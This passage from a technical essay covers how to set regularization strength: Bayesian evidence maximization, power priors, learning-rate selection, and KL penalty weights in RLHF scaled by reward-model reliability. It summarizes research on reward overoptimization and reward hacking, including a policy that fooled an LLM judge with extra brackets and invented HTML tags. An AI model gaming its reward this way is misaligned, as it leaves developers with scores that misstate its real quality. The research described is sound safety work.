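This is reasonable if the prior is a guess about the world, because someone who guessed that μ was near 0 and then measured 9 should suspect the guess. But it is a poor way to set a safeguard. Suppose a fault in the instrument adds 6 to every measurement, so that the average is 9 instead of 3. With λ fixed at 4, the fault moves the estimate by 3. With evidence maximization, it moves the estimate by 6.2, because the fault also cuts the weight to a tenth of what it would have been. The calculation takes the noise model as given, so it treats any large disagreement between the data and the prior as an error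 in the prior. A developer who adds a penalty because the data or reward might be faulty does not want the weight to fall when a fault occurs.

The estimate is also very uncertain here. Every τ from 1.2 to 9.4 makes the observed average at least half as likely as the best τ does, and λ varies sixtyfold over that range. More measurements of μ would not help much, because μ is a single draw from the prior. The estimate improves with the number of parameters that share the prior. With 100 quantities drawn from a prior with τ² = 1, each measured with a standard error of 1, the estimate of τ² would typically be within about 0.3 of the truth. Evidence maximization therefore suits a ridge regression with hundreds of comparable coefficients far better than a problem with one unknown.

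### Old data as the prior

In medicine, the prior often comes from an earlier trial. A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to an exponent a between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ (likelihood of the old data)ᵃ × initial prior(θ)

At a = 1, the old data count in full, and at a = 0 they don't count at all.

Suppose the prior in the running example came from four earlier measurements that averaged 0, with the same noise and a flat initial prior. The power prior then has a variance of 1/a, so λ = 4a, which is the effective number of old measurements. Full pooling (a = 1) gives an estimate of 1.5, the average of all eight measurements. Maximizing the evidence gives a = 1/8, so the four old measurements together count as half of one. Limiting a to at most 1 also prevents the infinite weight in the table above. If the new measurements averaged 1, maximizing the evidence under this limit would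 give full pooling and an estimate of 0.5.

An analyst can instead put a prior on the weight a and update it with Bayes' rule. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) prove a result for a broad class of regression models as both datasets grow in proportion. If the estimates from the old and new data differ by any fixed amount, the posterior for a concentrates at 0. It does not concentrate at 1 even if the datasets agree perfectly.

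Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, show that with a uniform prior on a, the mean of a can rise from 0.5 to at most 0.6, even with unlimited new data that match the old estimate exactly. In their example, two trials of the same two drugs found risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17, yet the posterior for a was almost the same as the uniform prior. They suggest that this is because the relevant unit of information is the dataset, and there are only two, however many patients each contains. Choosing a by maximizing the evidence instead does allow full pooling.

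An exponent near zero sounds like a complete loss of trust, but it can conceal a steady one. Suppose the old and new averages differ by 0.5, each set has n measurements with a noise standard deviation of 2, and the analyst maximizes the evidence:

| Measurements in each set | Exponent a | Old measurements that still count |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000016 | 16 |

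λ, in the last column, levels off at 4/0.5² = 16, the Bayesian weight for someone who expects the two populations to differ by about 0.5. The exponent falls because it expresses a constant amount of trust as a fraction of a growing dataset.

Shen and colleagues propose that the analyst choose the prior on *a* by stating the largest tolerable difference between the datasets. The analyst must then judge how similar the populations are, and two datasets alone are not enough to make that judgement.

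### The pull towards pretrained weights

A neural network has plenty of parameters that can share a prior, but nobody can average the likelihood over millions of weights exactly. A common substitute is the evidence lower bound. It replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution q:

average log-likelihood under q − KL(q‖prior)

This bound is never higher than the log evidence, and equals it when q is the true posterior. A program can therefore raise the bound by adjusting q and τ together.

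Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, applied this to several priors for fine-tuning, including the one behind L²-SP, which pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. Their q is a normal distribution with the same variance s² for every weight. If there are D weights, the best prior variance is

τ² = s² + (squared distance between q's mean and the pretrained weights) / D

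The s² term has the same function as dividing by γ. In the running example, the true posterior has variance 0.89 and the squared estimate is 7.11, so their sum is again 8.

The standard bound worked badly with a large network. Harvey and colleagues compared two versions of an image classifier, both fine-tuned on 1,000 images. The bound was higher for the version with 28.6% accuracy on new images than for the version with 87.3%. When they multiplied the likelihood term by κ = D/N, the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples, the bound became higher for the more accurate version.

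The new objective also saved time. On 50,000 images, a conventional search tried 36 combinations of penalty weights at each of four learning rates. Each run took 37 minutes, and the full search took 88.5 hours. Learning the penalty weights during training left only the four learning rates to search, which took 2.2 hours. It was as accurate as the conventional search or better on small training sets, and about as accurate on large ones. The time saved depends on how thorough the search is, and the 2024 paper reported a 16-hour search for L²-SP. A rival method that approximates the evidence with second derivatives took 4.7 hours.

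### Whether the multiplier expresses trust

Taken literally, κ means that each training example counts as D/N examples. The classifier had more than a million parameters, so each of the 1,000 images counted more than 1,000 times. The images can't plausibly carry that much information, and a bigger network would raise κ without making them any more reliable.

Harvey and colleagues trace the failure of the standard bound to the shape of q. In their regression with 20 observations and 1,024 parameters, the data can inform at most 20 directions in parameter space. The true posterior is narrow in those directions and as wide as the prior in the other 1,004. But q has a single variance for all 1,024 directions, so the uninformed ones largely determine that variance.

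With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and functions of typical size 1, their formula puts the best s² under the standard bound at 0.34 for 1,024 parameters and 0.998 for a million. In the million-parameter case, q is practically the prior, and predictions drawn from it are mostly noise. Setting κ = D/N makes s² about 0.01 for both parameter counts.

So the multiplier seems to compensate for a poor approximation. If q could match the true posterior, as it can in the running example, the standard bound would already give the right τ, and multiplying the likelihood would just count the same measurements repeatedly. The 2024 paper also justifies the multiplier on the grounds that the new objective is still a lower bound on the evidence, because the log-probability of a class label is never positive. This is true for every multiplier above 1, so it isn't a reason to choose D/N in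 particular. Harvey and colleagues found that multipliers far above D/N had much the same effect as removing the penalty.

The repair changes the balance between the data and the pretrained weights. The formula for τ² doesn't contain κ, but the effective weight on half the squared distance from the pretrained weights becomes 1/(κτ²) instead of 1/τ². With κ at 1,000, the pull toward the pretrained weights is 1,000 times weaker than the learned τ alone would suggest. A developer who read τ as an estimate of how far the right weights lie from the pretrained ones would therefore overestimate how strongly the method had held the weights near them. Harvey and colleagues say that D/N needs more theoretical support outside the cases they studied, and that their method underestimates uncertainty far from the training data.

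Cold posteriors, another adjustment in Bayesian deep learning, are easy to confuse with this one, but they multiply the whole log-posterior, including the log-prior, by a number above 1. In the running example with τ = 1, a factor of 2 leaves the estimate at 1.5 and halves the posterior variance from 0.5 to 0.25. Doubling only the log-likelihood would move the estimate to 2.

### Setting the loss scale on held-out data

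Evidence maximization requires a likelihood, and a general loss does not determine its scale η. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) explain in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* that giving η a prior and estimating it along with everything else from the same data does not work.

In the running example, the task loss is never below 6, so exp(−ηL) is largest at η = 0 for every value of μ, whatever the measurements are. Subtracting 10 from the loss doesn't change which μ is best, but it makes the loss −4 at μ = 3, where exp(−ηL) then grows without limit as η rises. The estimate of η therefore depends on an arbitrary constant. A Gaussian likelihood avoids this through a normalizing factor that grows with η. Adding such a factor to a general loss would turn it into a model of how the data arose, and the analyst chose a loss to avoid specifying such a model.

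Lee and colleagues instead split the data. They compute the posterior for each η on one part, and score it by the probability it gives to the other part. This still uses a probability model for the scoring, though the model may be wrong. They offer two scores:

- The pooled score is the joint probability of all the held-out data. It favours posteriors that put high density on the best parameter value.
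- The product score multiplies the probabilities of the held-out observations taken one at a time. It favours good predictions of a single new observation.

Their formulas for a normal mean can be applied to the running example, with τ = 1 and an unlimited supply of held-out measurements:

| True value of μ | λ from the pooled score | Estimate | λ from the product score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
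| 2 | 1.6 | 2.15 | 2.0 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.66 | 19 | 0.53 |

Choosing the weight by the pooled score gives a slightly worse estimate but a narrower posterior. Both scores lead to a lower weight when the truth is far from the prior mean and a higher weight when it is close. Held-out data therefore test the prior directly, which the noise in the training data can't do because it reflects only the measurements.

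The test requires held-out measurements, which an analyst with little data must take away from training. With unlimited held-out measurements, the analyst could average them and ignore the prior. The product score also becomes uninformative when the training set is large relative to the model, because predictions then barely depend on η. Held-out calibration is most useful when there are many parameters and a limited number of examples for each. If the held-out data share a fault with the training data, the chosen weight will again be too low.

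### Matching information, coverage or predictions

Other methods choose η without setting aside data. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares four of them, which have different goals.

| Method | What η should achieve |
|---|---|
| SafeBayes, by Grünwald and van Ommen | The smallest total error when the posterior from earlier observations predicts the next one |
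| Information matching, by Holmes and Walker | The same expected gain in information as an ordinary Bayesian update under a correct model |
| Information matching, by Lyddon and colleagues | The same large-sample information as a bootstrap, which refits the model to randomly reweighted data |
| Coverage matching, by Syring and Martin | 95% regions that contain the best parameter value 95% of the time |

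With one parameter, Lyddon and colleagues' rule is η = J/I, where J is the average curvature of the loss and I is the average squared gradient at the best fit. In the running example, J is 1 and the squared deviations of the four measurements average 3, so I is 3 and η = 1/3. With τ = 1, this gives λ = 3 and an estimate of 1.71. With more measurements, the value of I would approach the noise variance of 4, and η would approach the Bayesian value of 1/4.

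Information matching therefore estimates the noise, but the developer still has to supply τ. The derivation compares the two distributions in the limit of unlimited data, where the prior has no influence, so making the prior ten times narrower would not change η.

In Wu and Martin's hardest regression test, 5% of observations had far noisier outcomes than the rest, but the model assumed equal noise. Setting η to 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian update.

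| Method | η, 100 observations | Coverage | η, 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage matching | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Coverage matching performed best, as expected when methods are judged by coverage. The average squared error of the estimates was the same for all four methods, 0.07 with 100 observations and 0.02 with 400. In these tests, η changed the posterior's spread but not its centre. The tests therefore provide little evidence about which method would best balance the data against a prior strong enough to move the estimate.

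When the model was badly wrong, no method of choosing the weight made its intervals reliable, and choosing a suitable loss mattered more than fine-tuning the loss's scale. In a medical example, Wu and Martin estimated the smallest improvement that patients notice, using a logistic regression with the wrong shape. In the worst case with 400 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 23% and 29% of the time. Replacing the likelihood with a loss that targets this threshold directly raised coverage to 96% with coverage matching, but only to 62% with SafeBayes.

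Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, proposes a more cautious form of information matching. With several parameters, I and J are matrices, and the rule is

η = tr(JM) / tr(IM)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and M is a matrix that the analyst chooses. With one parameter, M cancels and the rule gives J/I, as before. The two rules differ when some parameters are harder to estimate than others. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and two quantities have noise variances of 1 and 5. Lyddon and colleagues' rule averages 1 and 1/5, which gives η = 0.6. Onizuka's rule with the simplest M divides 1 by the average variance of 3 and gives 0.33.

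In a regression with uneven noise and 100 observations, Onizuka's rule achieved 91.9% coverage for 95% regions, compared with 45.3% for Lyddon and colleagues' rule. The simulations did not include coverage matching because it was too slow. On a dataset of 88 house sales, coverage matching took 132 seconds, while the two formulas took less than 0.2 seconds. Both rules rely on the large-sample limit, so they leave the strength of the prior to the analyst. Onizuka suggests that small samples, where the prior matters, may need a different approximation.

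For larger models, speed determines which methods are practical. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) selects η for a model of how the senses of ancient words change, where a single fit could take hours. SafeBayes would have required a new fit for each added observation, and coverage matching would have required many fits to resampled data. The data were also too sparse to estimate I and J well.

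They instead simulated new datasets from the fitted model and compared their log-likelihoods with that of the real data. An overfitted model makes the real data look unusually probable, and lowering η reduces this effect. They chose the lowest η at which the real data still passed a test at the 10% level. This improved predictions in every example they tried, but they describe the work as exploratory and note that cases where the approach fails are easy to construct.

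## Setting the weight by the reliability of the reward and the reference

A reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything its labellers saw. A regularization weight based on trust would depend on how large the errors in those scores are, how fast they grow as the policy moves away from the reference, and what the reference already does well. Neither the size of the reward nor the measured KL divergence shows how large those errors are.

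### Dividing the weight by the reward's reliability

Let V be the true reward of a response, meaning what the developer actually wants, and let U be the measured reward. Suppose that the best prediction of V from U is a straight line,

predicted V = k · U + constant

with k between 0 and 1. If U is V plus independent noise and both are normally distributed, k is the variance of V divided by the variance of U. For example, if V has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, k is 0.25.

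Suppose also that each nat of divergence from the reference costs the developer β* units of true reward, perhaps through lost abilities that the reward doesn't measure. The aim is then to maximize the expected V minus β* · KL. Nobody observes V during training, but the prediction can take its place. Leaving out the constant, this gives

k · E[U] − β* · KL = k · ( E[U] − (β*/k) · KL )

The regularization weight used with the measured reward should therefore be β*/k. A k of 0.25 quadruples the weight, and a k of 0 makes it infinite, which keeps the policy at the reference. The prediction stays valid at the best policy because tilting the reference by the measured reward changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of responses at a given score.

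Here are the results for k = 0.25 and β* = 0.25, using the formulas for a normally distributed reward:

| β | Divergence (nats) | Rise in measured reward | Rise in true reward | Rise in true reward minus cost of divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 16 | 4 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

A developer who trusted the reward completely would set β to 0.25. The true reward would rise by 4, but the loss from divergence would be 8, so the developer would have done better not to train at all.

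The rule corrects for units as well as reliability. Multiplying the measured reward by 10 divides k by 10 and so multiplies the weight by 10. k is zero for a reward model trained on coin flips, however much its scores vary.

The Bayesian weight in the running example has the same form. One unit of task loss corresponds to 1/σ² = 0.25 nats of evidence, and the prior's weight is 1/τ² = 1, so λ is 1/0.25 = 4.

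Unlike a fixed β, the weight also responds to extra evidence. If more human comparisons cut the noise variance from 3 to 1, k rises to 0.5 and the weight falls from 1 to 0.5. Even with a perfect reward, the weight falls only to β*, which is a judgement about the reference and can't be determined from reward data.

To estimate k, a developer needs judgements from outside the reward model. The developer can, for example, have people rate a sample of responses, then fit a line that predicts their ratings from the reward model's scores. Random noise in the ratings makes the slope less certain but does not bias it.

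### Why Gaussian errors set no limit

In the table, the true reward keeps rising as β falls, although three-quarters of the variance in the measured reward is noise. The same happens whenever the two rewards are jointly normal with a positive correlation ρ. With a budget of K nats, the measured reward rises by √(2K) of its standard deviations, and the true reward rises by

ρ · √(2K)

of its own. Even at ρ = 0.1, a budget of 200 nats raises the true reward by 2 standard deviations. Noise of this kind wastes divergence but never makes it harmful. A finite best budget therefore requires a cost of leaving the reference, errors that grow with distance from it, or errors with heavy tails.

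### The overoptimization experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), OpenAI researchers measured the effects of optimizing against imperfect reward models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

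When they optimized language models against the smaller reward models, the true reward rose and then fell, while the measured reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the results well:

rise in true reward = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

The curve peaks at a divergence of exp(2a/b − 2), where a and b are fitted constants. That is 7.4 nats if a/b is 2 and 55 nats if a/b is 3. Larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so they supported much larger divergence budgets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward.

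Independent Gaussian noise cannot produce such a peak. The OpenAI researchers attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the added length has stopped improving them.

The researchers also varied the KL penalty. At any given divergence, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, although the measured reward was higher with it. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, and its weight, β, affected the true reward only by changing the divergence at which training ended. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

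A budget set for one optimization method also doesn't carry over to another. Picking the best of n sampled responses produces a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 10 nats for n = 60,000. With this method, both the gains and the later decline occurred at much lower divergences than with reinforcement learning.

### Errors that grow with distance

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures the mismatch between the policy's responses and the reward model's training data with a coverage coefficient, √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most this coefficient times its root-mean-square error on the training data.

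If the training data came from the reference and the measured reward is normally distributed, the coefficient for the best policy with a budget of K nats is e^K. That is 2.7 at 1 nat and about 3,000 at 8 nats. Measured in standard deviations of the measured reward, with a root-mean-square error of ε, the guaranteed rise in true reward is therefore

√(2K) − ε · e^K

apart from a small constant. With ε = 0.1, this is largest at 1.7 nats. With ε = 0.01, it is largest at 3.6 nats, so making the reward ten times more accurate only about doubles the budget. This is a worst case, and actual errors probably grow more slowly.

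Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also derive a budget that grows slowly with the data. In their model, each possible response has a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so the best a policy can do is find the top response among those compared. They prove that the gain is at most

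σ · √( 2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats, extra divergence cannot raise this limit. Even at p = 1, the most generous case, the useful budget rises only from 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons to 13.3 nats with 300,000. If the spread of the measured reward stays the same, the matching β falls by only 27%, despite 500 times as much data.

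Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. For the smallest reward model they trained, the formula with √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, and a formula with ln M explained 99.0%. That difference is too small to distinguish the two, but both did far better than formulas with √M or M. The responses were chosen or reweighted from a fixed sample rather than generated by a newly trained policy, and with 8,192 responses per prompt, best-of-n selection could not exceed a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

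### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the measured reward has a heavy tail under the reference, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence close to zero.

Suppose the reference has a probability of 1/t² of producing a response that scores above t. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average score by about 10 or more. Its divergence is

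0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats

If the policy produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, its average reward rises by at least 10 with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.00015 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require 50 nats.

A KL penalty hardly restrains such a policy. At β = 100, the penalty is about 8 in the first case and 0.015 in the second. The β*/k rule fails too, because the best prediction of V is no longer linear. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, responses with extremely high scores are on average no better than ordinary ones.

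The opposite holds for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper bound, lowering β towards zero then raises it without limit. Independence is essential. In one of their examples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the measured reward contains large Gaussian errors only for responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. The highest scores then almost all belong to these middling responses. (Kwa and colleagues put the average true reward of the top scorers at 0 in the limit. It should be 1, because the best of the middling responses need the least error to reach a high score, but it still stops growing.)

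Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They searched for inputs with extreme scores, but a policy that spent 1% of its outputs on the highest-scoring one would gain only about 0.02 in reward while diverging from the reference by about 13 nats. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline in the OpenAI experiments, and the researchers suspect that errors there depended on the true reward. They could not rule out extreme scores that their search missed.

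### Penalties based on the reward model's uncertainty

Another approach is to lower the reward of individual responses when the reward model is unsure about them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can make the distribution of possible rewards worse but must pay β for each nat of change. If that distribution is normal, the reward to use in training is

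mean − variance/(2β)

With β = 0.5, a response whose reward has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets an adjusted reward of 1.0. A response with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets 1.76, so the more certain response now ranks higher.

If every response were equally uncertain, this adjustment would subtract the same amount from each score and leave the policy unchanged, but the β*/k rule would still raise the regularization weight if the scores were unreliable.

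The caution doesn't follow from Bayes' rule either. Hahami and colleagues show that the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it, because averaging exp(r/β) favours responses that might be excellent. The two responses would then score 3.0 and 1.84. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that using the same β for both the adversary and the KL penalty is a simplification. Halving β doubles the penalty for uncertainty but weakens the pull towards the reference.

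The formula needs an accurate estimate of the variance. Developers often train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ, but with five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%. A larger ensemble doesn't fix errors that all its members share. If every reward model has learned to reward length, they will all give similarly high scores to a long, empty answer, and the estimated variance will be low just where the policy is exploiting them.

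Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, need only one reward model. They calculate how far its final layer would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign, which would turn encouragement into discouragement. They then multiply the advantage by

1 − ε / (that distance)

With ε = 0.02, a distance of 0.05 gives a factor of 0.6, and a distance of 0.01 gives −1, which reverses the update. The method had the highest win rate in most of the paper's tests on summarization and instruction following. However, it accounts for errors only in the final layer, so it can miss a fault in the features passed to that layer.

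*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to reweight GRPO's advantages. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose internal features are unusual for the fine-tuned reference model, which comes closer to measuring how far a response is from familiar ones. The developer still has to tune the strength of that penalty.

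### Changing the reference instead of the weight

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied reference resets, which replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this is the same as using a smaller β. Each round multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β), so i rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(i · r/β), the same factor as one round at β/i. In the two-answer example, two rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of answer B from 20% to 40% and then to 65%, and one round at β = 0.5 also raises it to 65%.

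In practice, the results differed. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had a stronger reward model compare the summaries with reference summaries. These are the win rates:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also tried a range of weights with a fixed reference, and none matched the resets. The choice of reference evidently affects the outcome even when the ideal optimum is the same. They attribute the resets' advantage to long rounds of training, which they say lead the policy to flat regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. Resets also require many more training steps, which may account for some of the gain. On a second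 task, instruction following, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty for only one of three model sizes.

A developer can also blend references. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalize divergence from both the original model and the current policy. They prove that this equals a single penalty towards a blend, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

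(original probability)^α · (current probability)^(1−α)

If the original model chooses B 20% of the time, the current policy chooses it 50% of the time and α is 0.5, the blend chooses it 33% of the time. On a helpfulness task, adding the second penalty to PPO raised the win rate over the original model from 81% to 88%. The blend also weakens the pull towards the original model, but a smaller weight alone does not explain the gain, because the reward was also higher at a given divergence.

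### What leaving the reference costs

The harm represented by β* has to come from losing something the reference does well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured one example of this, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of new skill, reinforcement learning preserved the old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty.

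Forgetting followed the KL divergence of the tuned model from the original, measured on the new task. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from a toy experiment, in which a small network learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even while the researchers tracked how well it still recognized clothing. For the language models, the R² was 0.71. In the toy experiment, the distance between the old and new parameters predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of at most 0.58. This counts against penalizing parameter distance when the aim is to preserve abilities.

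*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. In some comparisons, the model that diverged more did not forget more. A developer can therefore use forgetting to get a rough value for β*, but should measure forgetting on the abilities in question instead of assuming a fixed loss per nat of divergence.

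Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a reason why training without a penalty can stay close to the reference. They prove that, under certain conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the perfectly scoring policy with the smallest divergence from its starting point. This may be part of why several recent recipes work without a KL penalty.

### Rewards that a program can check

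The case for a smaller penalty on verifiable rewards fits the β*/k rule. If a program checks the final answer, k should be close to 1, and a reward limited to 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, with either a rule or another language model judging correctness. The judge saw the right answer as well as the response. The table shows accuracy on new problems:

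| Method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy with the reliable reward and raised it with the unreliable one, as we would expect if the right weight depends on trust. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags.

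Gradient regularization did best in every column, although it uses no reference. It penalizes the squared gradient norm of the expected reward, which steers training towards flat regions. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could also favour regions that are flat but wrong.

Even a rule-based reward can be an incomplete measure of what the developer wants. In another test with harder problems and no regularization, accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. The rule scored each answer correctly, but the average reward did not show that the model was getting worse at the hardest problems.

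### Trust that varies by prompt and behaviour

A single weight also assumes that the reward is equally reliable for all prompts. Suppose k is 0.9 for mathematics prompts and 0.1 for poetry prompts, and β* is 0.09. The right weights are 0.1 for mathematics and 0.9 for poetry, so any single β is wrong for at least one of them.

Multiplying each measured reward by its own k would solve this, because β* would then be the right weight for both. But the developer would have to estimate k separately for each kind of prompt and keep checking it as the policy changes. And GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo the correction, since it cancels any factor that applies to all the rewards for a prompt.

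Setting β is harder when the reference deserves more trust on some parts of a response than on others. The reference for Tang and colleagues' driving planner had learned from human drivers, some of whom were speeding, so it was a good guide to steering but a poor one to speed. A KL penalty weights each nat of divergence equally in both, so raising β would preserve the speeding along with the steering. Removing the speeding drivers from the reference's training data would address the problem more directly than any choice of β.
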